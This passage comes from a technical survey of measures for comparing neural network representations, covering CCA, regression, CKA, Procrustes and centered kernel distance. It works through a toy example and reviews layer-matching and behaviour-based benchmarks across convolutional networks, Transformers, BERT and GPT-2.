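A more direct comparison predicts one layer from the other. For each neuron in $X$, a researcher finds the weighted sum of $Y$'s neurons that comes closest to it, and then calculates what fraction of $X$'s total variance these predictions explain:

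$$R^2_{\text{LR}} = 1 - \frac{\min_B \|X - YB\|_F^2}{\|X\|_F^2} = \frac{\|Q_Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X\|_F^2}.$$

Any invertible linear map of $Y$ leaves the score unchanged, because the fitted weights $B$ can undo it. Stretching $X$ changes the score unless the fit is perfect, because it changes how much each direction contributes to the total variance. In the example, $X$ and $Z$ predict each other perfectly, so the score is 1.

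The result depends on which layer is used to predict the other. If a third layer contains only the first column of $Z$, then $Z$ predicts it perfectly, but it explains only 10% of the variance of $Z$, because that column has a sum of squares of 2 out of a total of 20. Regression is closely related to PWCCA. Kornblith and colleagues showed that the projection-weighted formula becomes $R^2_{\text{LR}}$ when both the correlations and the individual products in the weights are squared.

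### Layers as wide as the number of inputs

Similarity measures that are unchanged by every invertible linear map stop working when layers are wide. Kornblith and colleagues proved that if $X$ and $Y$ both have $D$ neurons and rank $N$, where $N$ is the number of inputs, such a measure $s$ must give them the same score against any third layer $T$. A layer has rank $N$ when no input's row is a weighted sum of the other rows, which is possible only if $D \ge N$.

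The proof constructs a linear map that turns one layer into the other. Add $D - N$ rows to $X$ to make a square, invertible matrix $X'$, and do the same with $Y$ to make $Y'$. The matrix $A = X'^{-1} Y'$ is then invertible, and $X'A = Y'$. The first $N$ rows of this equation give $XA = Y$. Since the measure ignores $A$,

$$s(X, T) = s(XA, T) = s(Y, T).$$

If a layer has enough neurons, a linear map can move the $N$ inputs to any other set of independent positions. The activations of a well-trained network and a table of random numbers then get the same score. Centering makes the limit slightly stricter, because the rows of a centered matrix add up to zero, so its rank is at most $N - 1$. With the four inputs of the example, CCA would give a perfect score to any two layers that each had three independent directions.

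The problem begins before this limit. If two layers consist of unrelated random numbers, the average $R^2_{\text{CCA}}$ is about $D/(N-1)$, where $D$ is now the width of the wider layer. Two such layers of 500 neurons would therefore score about 0.5 on 1,000 inputs.

Convolutional layers easily reach the limit. A layer that applies 16 filters at every position of a 32-by-32-pixel image has 16,384 activations per image after flattening, more than the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set. Raghu and colleagues suggested treating each position in each image as a separate input when comparing corresponding layers. The layer's activation matrix then has 16 columns and more than ten million rows.

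Another problem with flattening is that measures which allow any rotation of the flattened layer treat an image with scrambled pixels as equivalent to the original. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues point this out in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) and design a measure for convolutional layers that ignores shifts of the whole image but detects scrambling.

Measures that ignore even more kinds of change are less useful. Mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one variable from another, is unchanged by any invertible map, linear or not. If every step of a network is invertible, each layer contains all the information in the input, so mutual information is the same for every pair of layers. Kornblith and colleagues concluded that mutual information is not useful for comparing representations.

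### Centered kernel alignment

CKA starts from the matrix $XX^\top$, which has a row and a column for every input. The entry for inputs $i$ and $j$ is the dot product of their activations, which is large when the two inputs produce similar patterns. To compare two such matrices, one multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. A short identity makes this cheap to calculate:

$$\operatorname{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top) = \|Y^\top X\|_F^2.$$

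The left side compares similarities between inputs. The right side takes the dot product of every neuron in one layer with every neuron in the other, squares them and adds them up. The two are always equal, so a comparison of arrangements is also a comparison of neurons that needs no matching. Dividing by the size of each matrix gives linear CKA:

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

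The similarity of two layers is the cosine of the angle between their matrices of similarities, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Statisticians had long known this measure as the RV coefficient.

For the example, the numerator is $2^2 + 6^2 = 40$. The denominator is $\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2} \times \sqrt{2^2 + 18^2} \approx 51.2$, so CKA is about 0.78. Unlike CCA, it detects that $Z$ has stretched one direction. A rotation has no such effect. Turning the square by 45 degrees changes every entry of $X$, but for any rotation matrix $R$,

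$$(XR)(XR)^\top = X R R^\top X^\top = XX^\top,$$

so the similarities between inputs stay the same and CKA between $X$ and $XR$ is exactly 1. Uniform scaling multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor and also has no effect. The numerator alone, divided by $(N-1)^2$, is the linear form of a measure called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which does grow with the scale of the activations.

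Other versions of CKA replace the dot product with a different function of two inputs, called a kernel. The most common alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

$$k(x_i, x_j) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x_i - x_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $x_i$ is now the row of activations for input $i$. It equals 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 with distance. With kernel matrices $K$ and $L$ for the two layers, and a matrix $H$ that centers their rows and columns, the general formula is

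$$\text{CKA}(K, L) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(KHLH)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(KHKH)\, \operatorname{tr}(LHLH)}}.$$

The bandwidth $\sigma$ controls how far apart two inputs can be before the kernel gives them a similarity near zero. Kornblith and colleagues set it to a fraction of the median distance between inputs in each layer, so that uniformly scaling a layer's activations doesn't change the result.

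*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that RBF CKA with a small bandwidth emphasizes local structure, meaning which inputs are close neighbours. With a large bandwidth, it approaches linear CKA, as Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025) discuss in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*. This happens because the kernel is approximately $1 - \|x_i - x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma^2$ for large $\sigma$, and centering a table of squared distances recovers the dot products up to a constant factor.

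For $X$ and $Z$, RBF CKA is about 0.84 when the bandwidth is the median distance, compared with 0.78 for linear CKA. When the bandwidth is a fifth of the median, RBF CKA is almost exactly 1, but only because, in both layers, each of the four inputs then counts as similar to itself and to no other input. Larger sets of inputs contain closer neighbours, so the score is less likely to become meaningless in this way. Kornblith and colleagues found that the two kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments.

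### CKA as a weighted form of CCA

Both measures can be written in terms of principal components. Let $u_X^i$ be a list of length 1 that records where each input falls along the $i$-th principal component of $X$, and let $\lambda_X^i$ be the sum of squares along that component, which is proportional to its variance. For layers with $D_X \le D_Y$, Kornblith and colleagues showed that

$$R^2_{\text{CCA}} = \frac{1}{D_X} \sum_{i} \sum_{j} \left(u_X^i \cdot u_Y^j\right)^2,$$

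$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i} \sum_{j} \lambda_X^i \lambda_Y^j \left(u_X^i \cdot u_Y^j\right)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_X^i)^2}\, \sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_Y^j)^2}}.$$

CCA and CKA both compare every component of one layer with every component of the other and square the agreement. CCA adds up the squares without weighting them. CKA first multiplies each square by the variances of both components, so a pair of components that each explain 30% of their layer's variance counts 900 times as much as a pair that each explain 1%. Linear regression is in between, because it multiplies each square only by the variance of the component in the predicted layer.

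In the example, the components of $X$ have sums of squares of 2 and 2, and those of $Z$ have 2 and 18. The components coincide, so CKA is $(2 \times 2 + 2 \times 18)/51.2$, which is 0.78 as before. CCA is $(1 + 1)/2 = 1$. Whitening makes all the variances equal, so for two layers of the same width, CKA after whitening equals $R^2_{\text{CCA}}$.

### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance compares the two sets of activations directly after rotating one to fit the other. Its square is

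$$d^2(X, Y) = \min_{Q} \|X - YQ\|_F^2,$$

where $Q$ can be any rotation or reflection. If the layers have different widths, one adds columns of zeros to the narrower one. The best $Q$ comes from the singular value decomposition of $X^\top Y$. If $X^\top Y = U S V^\top$, then $Q = V U^\top$, and the distance that remains is

$$d^2(X, Y) = \|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\,\|X^\top Y\|_*.$$

The last term contains the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values on the diagonal of $S$.

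For $X$ and $Z$ the squared distance is $4 + 20 - 2 \times 8 = 8$. Part of this comes from the greater overall size of $Z$. After each matrix is divided by its Frobenius norm, the formula becomes

$$2 - \frac{2 \times 8}{\sqrt{4} \times \sqrt{20}} \approx 0.21.$$

This normalized version runs from 0 for layers that match perfectly to 2 for layers with nothing in common. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) notes that another way to remove scale is to use the angle between the two matrices after the best rotation. For $X$ and $Z$, the cosine of this angle is $8/\sqrt{80}$, or about 0.89.

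CCA is also a form of Procrustes comparison. Williams and colleagues showed that whitening both layers and then finding the best rotation gives an angle whose cosine is the mean canonical correlation. They also defined partial whitening, which replaces the centered matrix $X$ with

$$X\left(\alpha I + (1 - \alpha)(X^\top X)^{-1/2}\right).$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ leaves the layer unchanged, and setting $\alpha = 0$ whitens it completely. For $X$ and $Z$, the cosine rises from 0.89 at $\alpha = 1$ to 0.94 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 1 at $\alpha = 0$. A researcher can choose how strongly the score responds to stretching, but no single setting is correct for every purpose. If the search covers only reorderings of the neurons instead of all rotations, the method becomes a strict neuron-by-neuron comparison.

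Williams and colleagues were mainly interested in distances that satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning the direct distance between two layers is never greater than the distance by way of a third. Procrustes distance satisfies it, but one minus CKA does not. If runs A and B each have a CKA of 0.87 with run C at some layer, one minus CKA is 0.13 for each pair, or 0.26 in total. But CKA between A and B can be as low as 0.5, which makes their direct distance 0.5. Two runs that are each close to a reference run by this measure may therefore be far from each other. The arccosine of CKA is an angle that does satisfy the inequality. In this example, it is about 30 degrees between C and each of the other runs, and at most about 60 degrees between A and B.

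### What each measure can detect

The table lists the changes that each measure ignores and its score for $X$ and $Z$.

| Measure | Ignores rotation | Ignores uniform scaling | Ignores any invertible linear map | $X$ and $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| SVCCA | Yes | Yes | Only if it keeps the same components | 1 |
| PWCCA | Second layer only | Yes | Second layer only | 1 |
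| Linear regression | Yes | Yes | Predicting layer only | 1 |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No | 0.78 |
| RBF CKA | Yes | If the bandwidth follows the median distance | No | 0.84 |
| Squared Procrustes distance | Yes | Only after normalization | No | 0.21 (0 is a perfect match) |

The table doesn't show how strongly a measure responds to a change that it does detect. Suppose that two layers each have eleven principal components, one with 90% of the variance and ten with 1% each. In one case the layers share only the large component, and the small ones are unrelated. In the other they share only the ten small components. The formulas give the following scores:

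| Measure | Only the large component shared | Only the ten small components shared |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Linear regression | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Linear CKA | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Squared Procrustes distance, normalized | 0.20 | 1.80 |

Two healthy networks from different seeds are more like the first case, which fits CKA's much better results in the layer-matching test. But CKA would be 0.999 whether the ten small components held only noise or held information that one of the networks had lost.

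Procrustes distance is less dominated by the large components than CKA is, so in the first case it still reflects the 10% of variance that the layers do not share. When the components of two layers line up one to one, CKA weights each pair by the product of their variances, and the Procrustes formula weights it by the square root of that product.

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) connects these scores to what a later layer could read from the activations. Suppose a researcher gives every input a random target value, fits a weighted sum of each layer's neurons to the targets, and compares the two layers' predictions. If the fit penalizes large weights, the best weights for a list of targets $t$ are proportional to $X^\top t$, and the predictions to $XX^\top t$. Averaged over many random targets, the dot product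 of the two layers' predictions is proportional to $\operatorname{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)$, the numerator of CKA. If the fit penalizes large predictions instead, the same procedure gives $R^2_{\text{CCA}}$.

CKA therefore measures average agreement on information that is easy to read out. Reading a low-variance direction takes large weights, so such directions contribute little to CKA. Harvey and colleagues also proved that a small Procrustes distance guarantees similar predictions on average. Two layers with a large Procrustes distance can still give similar predictions on average if they differ slightly in many directions, because the small differences add up in the distance but hardly affect the average prediction.

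The average gives every possible target equal weight, which is a limitation when one target matters more than the rest. A direction with 1% of the variance could be the only one that separates two classes. None of these measures uses the labels, so they would not give that direction extra weight.

Normalized measures cannot detect a change in overall scale. If a fault made every activation in a layer ten times too large without changing the pattern, CKA with a healthy run would be unaffected. Plain Procrustes distance would register it, and so would the centered kernel distance of Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*. This is the distance between the two centered similarity matrices, without the normalization that CKA applies:

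$$\text{CKD}^2 = \langle \bar{k}, \bar{k} \rangle + \langle \bar{h}, \bar{h} \rangle - 2 \langle \bar{k}, \bar{h} \rangle.$$

$\bar{k}$ and $\bar{h}$ contain the centered similarities between inputs in the two layers, each divided by the number of neurons, and the angle brackets denote the average product over all pairs of inputs. If one layer is $X$ and the other is $X$ with every activation doubled, CKA is 1 but the squared distance is 1.125. This sensitivity to scale is useful only if healthy runs of the same recipe have activations of similar size, which a researcher would have to check first. The distance also satisfies the triangle inequality, and its square, unlike CKA, has an unbiased estimator.

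The measures above also depend heavily on large distances between inputs. Islam and colleagues proposed manifold-approximated kernel alignment, which uses only each input's nearest neighbours. They tested it on points along a spiral and the same points along an S-shaped curve. Each point has the same neighbours on both curves, but the distances between far-apart points differ. The neighbour-based measure gave the pair a high score, while RBF CKA with the bandwidth at the median distance gave a low one. With a small enough bandwidth, RBF CKA also scored the pair as similar. A neighbour-based measure would suit checking whether two networks group the same images together, but it could miss a fault that moved whole groups of images without changing the neighbours within them.

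## Testing the measures by matching layers across training runs

Separately trained networks share their large principal components but few of their small ones. A measure that weights all components equally should therefore be poor at matching the same layer across two training runs. Kornblith and colleagues tested this by taking a layer from one network and using each measure to search for the corresponding layer in another.

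### The layer-matching test

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. The copies averaged 89.4% accuracy. The network has ten layers: eight convolutional layers, a pooling layer that averages each filter's output over the whole image, and the output layer. The researchers left out the output layer, so each search had nine candidates. They used the CIFAR-10 training images as comparison inputs.

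The test has four steps:

1. Take one layer of network A.
2. Calculate its similarity to each of the nine layers of network B.
3. Count the search as correct if the highest score belongs to the layer at the same position.
4. Repeat this for every layer and every ordered pair of networks, and report the fraction of correct searches.

For $K$ networks with $L$ candidate layers each, where $X_i^a$ is the activation matrix of layer $i$ in network $a$ and $s$ is the similarity measure,

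$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{K(K-1)L} \sum_{a \neq b} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_j\, s(X_i^a, X_j^b) = i\right].$$

Ten networks with nine layers each give 810 searches, and random guessing would get 1 in 9, or 11.1%, right. PWCCA and linear regression are asymmetric, so Kornblith and colleagues added the scores for both directions.

| Measure | Correct searches |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
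| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.8 of the median distance | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.4 | 99.1% |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.2 | 80.6% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |

Linear CKA failed in only about six of the 810 searches, while PWCCA did no better than chance. Kornblith and colleagues also tried SVCCA with other cutoffs for the components it keeps, but no cutoff recovered the order of the layers.

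Mean CCA did much worse than guessing, so it must have consistently given certain wrong layers higher scores than the right one. A likely cause is that the layers differ in width. The first two have 16,384 activations per image when flattened, and the last convolutional layers have 2,304. With 50,000 images, unrelated random numbers would have a mean squared correlation of about 0.33 at the larger width and 0.05 at the smaller. A wide candidate layer therefore has a higher baseline score, regardless of what it represents.

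Linear HSIC lacks only CKA's normalization, so the whole difference between 22.2% and 99.3% comes from removing the scale of the activations.

### Other architectures

In *Beyond Activation Alignment*, Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026) repeated the test on the same architecture with eight candidate layers and 1,024 images. They counted a match only if the two layers were each other's most similar. Linear CKA was right 94.4% of the time and Procrustes distance 66.0%. CCA was right 12.5% of the time, exactly one in eight, with no variation between networks. Each of the architecture's eight convolutional layers has more than 1,024 activations per image. If those were the layers compared, the theorem on wide layers implies that CCA had to rate every pair as equally similar.

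Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani also tested their own measure, which compares the small changes to an image that each layer responds to most strongly. With its best settings, it found the right layer 93.8% of the time. This measure doesn't use the distances between images, so its success is evidence that the correspondence between layers is real and not a product of how CKA works.

CKA's advantage nearly disappeared when Kornblith and colleagues tested Transformers. They trained ten models to translate English into German and compared the 12 sublayers of the part that reads the English sentence, recording activations at four points within each sublayer. Random guessing would find the right sublayer 8.3% of the time. Linear CKA found it in 73.6% to 95.6% of searches, depending on the point, and PWCCA in 87.0% to 96.1%.

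Width probably explains most of the change. All 12 sublayers are equally wide, so no candidate scores higher just for being wider. Kornblith and colleagues also used 75,804 tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than the number of neurons in a layer. If each layer had 512 neurons, a standard width for this architecture, unrelated random numbers would have a mean squared CCA correlation below 0.01.

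Linear CKA did worst on activations recorded just after the residual connection, which adds a sublayer's input to its output. This addition carries much of the signal from one sublayer to the next, so neighbouring sublayers may share the large components that dominate CKA. That would make the sublayers hard to tell apart.

Two later studies found that layers are harder to match in Transformers. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, trained ten convolutional networks (ResNet-18) and ten small vision Transformers (ViT-Ti) on CIFAR-10. Linear CKA identified the right block of layers 96.1% of the time in the convolutional networks but only 34.8% in the Transformers. The Transformer blocks are all equally wide, so equal width alone does not make the test easy. Procrustes distance scored below 20% on both architectures, compared with 66.0% in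 Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani's experiment. Balogh and Jelasity's formula does not divide out each layer's overall scale, which may account for some of the gap, because a layer with small activations can then seem close to every other layer.

Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, matched the layers of five GPT-2 small models and of five GPT-2 medium models. Linear CKA picked the correct layer 69% of the time for the small models and 61% for the medium ones, compared with 88% and 89% for their own method. This method goes through a text and stores a layer's activations at a given token only if it can't rebuild them well from those already stored. The similarity of two layers is the overlap between their lists of stored tokens.

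The table compares linear CKA with a CCA-based measure from each experiment.

| Networks | Candidates | Chance | Linear CKA | CCA-based measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional (Kornblith and colleagues) | 9 | 11.1% | 99.3% | 15.1% (SVCCA) |
| Small convolutional (Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani) | 8 | 12.5% | 94.4% | 12.5% (CCA) |
| ResNet-18 (Balogh and Jelasity) | 8 | 12.5% | 96.1% | 12.5% (PWCCA) |
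| Translation Transformer (Kornblith and colleagues) | 12 | 8.3% | 73.6–95.6% | 87.0–96.1% (PWCCA) |
| ViT-Ti (Balogh and Jelasity) | 12 | 8.3% | 34.8% | 8.3% (PWCCA) |
| GPT-2 small (Leask and colleagues) | 12 | 8.3% | 69% | 50% (SVCCA) |
| GPT-2 medium (Leask and colleagues) | 24 | 4.2% | 61% | 44% (SVCCA) |

Low accuracy doesn't always mean the measure is bad. If layers 6 and 7 of a network do almost the same thing, picking layer 7 instead of layer 6 is a small error, but it lowers accuracy as much as confusing the first layer with the last.

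### A change of seed against a change of depth

In the layer-matching test, all the candidates for each search come from one network. Ding and colleagues used a harder test that also compares distances between networks with distances within one network. They took two BERT models with 12 layers of 768 neurons, pretrained from different seeds. They calculated the distance from each layer of the first model to every layer of both models, and averaged the results over five pairs of models.

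Layer 7 of the first model was closer under PWCCA to every other layer of its own model than to layer 7 of the second, so a change of seed produced a larger distance than any change of depth. CKA placed the two seventh layers closer together than layer 7 and either layer 4 or layer 10 of the same model. Procrustes distance fell between the two measures, distinguishing a change of depth from a change of seed only when the layers were four or five apart.

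A measure can fail this test and still match layers well, as PWCCA did on the translation Transformers. For example, if changing the seed adds the same large amount to every distance between layers of different networks, a layer's counterpart is still the nearest one in the other network, but every other layer in the layer's own network is nearer.

Ding and colleagues suggest that this happens because CCA-based measures give a lot of weight to minor components, which carry over between the layers of one network but contain different noise in a network trained from a new seed.

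### Behaviour as the standard

Ding and colleagues did not treat PWCCA's failure as final. Their test relies on the intuition that changing the seed makes no important difference, which is sometimes wrong. Their 100 copies of BERT were fine-tuned with different seeds to judge whether one sentence implies another, and they did about equally well on ordinary sentences. But on pairs that share their words but not their meaning, such as "The judge thanked the actor" and "The actor thanked the judge", accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. A measure that rated all 100 copies as identical would look ideal on the seed test but miss this difference.

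Ding and colleagues therefore proposed comparing distances with differences in behaviour. The researcher collects a set of layers that differ in, for example, seed or depth, and chooses a behaviour $f$, such as the accuracy of a linear probe. The layer with the highest accuracy becomes the reference, $A$. For every other layer $B$, the researcher calculates the distance $d(A, B)$ and the difference in behaviour $|f(A) - f(B)|$. The measure's score is the rank correlation between the two lists, which is high if the layers furthest from the reference also behave most differently from it. They chose an accurate reference because two inaccurate models can make different mistakes, and so differ more from each other than either from an accurate one.

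For the BERT layers, this makes the seed test numerical. Probe accuracy depends mainly on depth, so a measure must respond more to depth than to seed to get a high correlation. Detecting the cases where the seed does matter also raises the correlation. The table gives the Spearman rank correlations for language models.

| What varies | Behaviour | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe accuracy, sentiment of film reviews | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
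| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe accuracy, matching questions to answers | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Seed of the last round of training | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Both seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Both seeds | Accuracy on sentences about quantities | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

PWCCA comes last in the first two rows, which agrees with the seed test. In the third row it comes first and CKA last, so some of PWCCA's sensitivity to the seed reflects real differences in behaviour. Those distances were calculated from activations on ordinary sentences, so the activations contained some information about how the models would handle misleading pairs they had not yet seen. PWCCA also did better than CKA when Ding and colleagues deleted principal components. Procrustes distance never did much worse than the top measure and had the best average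 across the language tests.

Ding and colleagues offered the last two rows and a similar test on image classifiers as a challenge for future measures. In the image test, they correlated distance with accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged images. The correlations were only 0.04 for CKA and 0.06 for Procrustes distance. They could not calculate PWCCA for this test because the layers had more neurons than there were images.

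Behaviour is also an incomplete standard. Two equally accurate networks can fail on different inputs, so a measure that finds a large distance between them isn't necessarily wrong. Ding and colleagues therefore expected correlations well below 1 on any single behaviour, and looked for measures that do well on many behaviours.

Balogh and Jelasity found a more serious problem with measures that use behaviour alone. They studied model stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a linear map with a constant shift. If the joined network classifies well, the two layers count as similar. When they trained the map to maximize accuracy, stitching identified the corresponding block in only 35.3% of searches between ResNet-18 networks. Even within a single network, it rated a block as most similar to itself only 63.8% of the time.

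They argue that the trained map produces activations that the later layers would never normally receive but that happen to lead to the right labels. When they instead fitted the map to reproduce the second network's activations and used the remaining error as the distance, the accuracy of matching layers between networks rose to 92.5%. Correct labels from a map trained to produce them are therefore weak evidence that the two layers were alike to begin with.

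### Larger benchmarks

*ReSi* extends this approach to 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (sets of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). Two of its six tests use groups of ten networks that differ only in random seed. One compares the similarity of two networks' representations with their difference in accuracy, and the other compares it with the difference in their individual predictions.

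The other four tests compare representations that should differ in a known way because of how the networks were trained or how deep the layers are. Three check whether a measure gives higher similarity to networks trained the same way than to networks trained with different amounts of label noise, different misleading shortcuts in the data, or different amounts of artificial variation in the inputs. The fourth checks whether similarity falls with the distance between layers of one network. *ReSi* groups layer matching with these four tests and notes that such tests are only as reliable as their assumptions about which representations should be similar.

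No measure did best throughout. Averaged over all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which measures how much an input's nearest neighbours in one layer overlap with its nearest neighbours in the other, ranked first for images.

A measure that did well on a task with one architecture often did poorly on the same task with another. PWCCA ordered BERT's layers perfectly by depth, with a correlation of 1.00, but its correlation on ResNet-18 was only 0.11. Scores also depended on how the representations were prepared. Two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they divide out each layer's overall scale scored 0.49 and 0.86 at separating BERT models trained with different amounts of label noise.

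The tests that use accuracy produced low correlations for nearly every measure. CKA's correlation was 0.36 for ResNet-18 and −0.06 for BERT. Ten networks give 45 pairs, but many pairs share a network, and healthy networks from different seeds usually have similar accuracy, which leaves little variation to track. Small differences between measures in these tests may therefore be due to chance.

*From Layers to Networks* applied the same tests in 2026 to measures that combine several layers. It converts each layer's table of similarities between inputs into the probabilities of a random walk, then multiplies the tables of several layers. Two inputs are strongly linked in the combined table if a walk with one step in each layer is likely to lead from one to the other. Comparing two networks' combined tables gives one score for the pair.

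For BERT, the combined version of CKA had a correlation of 0.43 with differences in accuracy, while the best earlier measure had 0.35. On Ding and colleagues' challenge, it raised the best correlation from 0.24 to 0.41 for antonyms and from 0.12 to 0.20 for quantities. But it scored −0.26 on one of the vision Transformers, where an older measure scored 0.47, and results on graphs were mixed. *From Layers to Networks* also used different layers for different architectures and tests. Some of the gains may come from this choice, which wasn't available for the single-layer measures.

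The ranking changes again when the task is to tell families of models apart. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) found that representational similarity analysis, the method from neuroscience, separated them best, though it did not stand out in *ReSi*. For comparing seeds, tests on similar networks that differ in seed are therefore more informative than a measure's overall rank.

### What a correct match proves

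A measure that passes the layer-matching test responds to something that healthy networks share at each depth and that differs between depths. Some of this may come from the architecture rather than training, because the architecture of a convolutional network fixes each layer's resolution and how much of the image each neuron covers, and both differ between layers. Kornblith and colleagues found that trained layers are much less similar to untrained ones than to each other, so training does change the representations. But they did not report how often CKA matches the layers of two untrained networks, which would show how much of the 99.3% accuracy comes from the architecture.

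The test also uses only the order of the scores. If one replaced CKA with $0.9 + 0.1 \times \text{CKA}$, every pair of layers would score at least 0.9, but the accuracy would still be 99.3%. Adding a different constant for each layer of the first network wouldn't change the accuracy either, because each search compares candidates for a single layer. A researcher who finds a CKA of 0.95 at layer 2 and 0.70 at layer 8 therefore can't use the test to conclude that the two runs agree less at layer 8.

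A CKA score depends partly on the number of comparison inputs. Umar and Laio note that CKA can be spuriously high when there are many neurons for each input. For two layers that each have $D$ unrelated random neurons, linear CKA over $N$ inputs is about $D/(N + D)$. With 1,000 neurons each, the layers would score about 0.5 on 1,000 inputs and about 0.09 on 10,000. Layer matching can still succeed if the true match scores higher than the other candidates.

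A higher similarity score doesn't always go with closer agreement in behaviour. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) divided ImageNet photographs into those that two networks labelled the same and those they labelled differently, then compared the networks' last hidden layers on each group. Measures that use the distances between all the inputs gave higher similarity scores on the photographs that the networks labelled differently. This doesn't show that disagreement makes layers more alike, because using different photographs can change a score by itself. For the same reason, a researcher can read a difference between two scores as a difference in agreement only if both scores come from the same comparison inputs.

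## Agreement between single neurons and extracted features

CKA compares whole layers, so a high score doesn't show that two networks have learned the same individual features. A feature is a property of the input that some part of a layer responds to, such as fur in a photograph or a comma in a sentence. Researchers have looked for shared features in single neurons and groups of neurons, and more recently in directions that a separate tool extracts from a layer. They usually find much less agreement than CKA indicates. The gap comes partly from how each network spreads information over its neurons and partly from the extraction tool.

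### Matching neurons

Li and colleagues looked for matching neurons across their ImageNet classifiers. They calculated the correlation between every neuron in a layer of one network and every neuron in the corresponding layer of another, using the ImageNet validation images. In convolutional layers, they counted each filter as one neuron.

They then paired the neurons in two ways. Many-to-one matching gives each neuron its most correlated counterpart, even if several neurons share the same one. One-to-one matching uses every neuron once and picks the pairing with the highest total correlation. The two methods agreed for most neurons, but where they differed, the one-to-one pairs were often much less correlated. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks may use different numbers of neurons for the same purpose. If one network has six filters for faces and the other has five, one-to-one matching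 leaves the sixth filter with an almost unrelated partner.

Many-to-one matching avoids this problem, but it still left many neurons without a good counterpart:

| Convolutional layer | Filters | No counterpart with a correlation above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

The best pairs in the early layers matched nearly perfectly. Li and colleagues got similar pairs when they replaced correlation with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships.

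They also tested whether a few neurons together could match a neuron that had no single counterpart in the other network. They predicted each neuron from a weighted sum of the other network's neurons, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 neurons gave a prediction error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 for all the neurons without the penalty. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 neurons did almost as well as all of them.

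The predictions for layers 3 to 5 were poor even without a penalty, but this may be due to the fitting procedure rather than the networks. Removing a penalty should normally allow a closer fit, yet in layer 4 the error was 0.478 without a penalty and 0.423 with a small one.

### Matching groups of neurons

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, replaced these separate tests with a single definition. Take a group of neurons $X$ in one network and a group $Y$ in the other, and let $z_v$ be the list of neuron $v$'s activations for all the inputs. The groups match if a weighted sum of the neurons in $Y$ can reproduce every neuron in $X$ to within a relative error $\varepsilon$,

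$$\min_{c} \Big\| z_x - \sum_{y \in Y} c_y z_y \Big\| \le \varepsilon \, \| z_x \| \quad \text{for every } x \in X,$$

and the neurons in $X$ can do the same for every neuron in $Y$.

Combining two matches always gives another match, so every pair of layers has one largest match that contains all the others. A simple procedure finds it by starting with all the neurons in both layers and repeatedly removing any that the remaining neurons in the other layer cannot reproduce, until there are none left to remove. The similarity of the layers is the fraction of neurons that remain. Wang and colleagues also looked for simple matches, which cannot be made by combining smaller ones. Many simple matches with one neuron from each layer would mean that the networks agree neuron by neuron.

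Wang and colleagues trained five networks from different seeds for each of several architectures, on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The similarity between networks was very low in most convolutional layers, and almost zero in deep networks. Layers near the input agreed more, as did layers near the output in the more accurate networks, but even these had few small simple matches. They left open whether the networks had learned different things or subspace matching was a poor measure.

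The definition itself can produce scores near zero for layers that have a lot in common. Consider again two layers that share one component with 90% of the variance and have ten unrelated components with 1% each, for which CKA is 0.999. If every neuron contains the components in those proportions, each layer can reproduce 90% of the sum of squares of any neuron in the other, which leaves a relative error of $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 0.32. Every neuron therefore matches at $\varepsilon = 0.35$, giving a similarity of 1, but none matches at $\varepsilon = 0.30$, giving a similarity of 0. In real layers the errors vary between neurons, but the procedure can still exaggerate differences, because each neuron it removes makes the neurons on the other side harder to reproduce.

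### The same geometry in different coordinates

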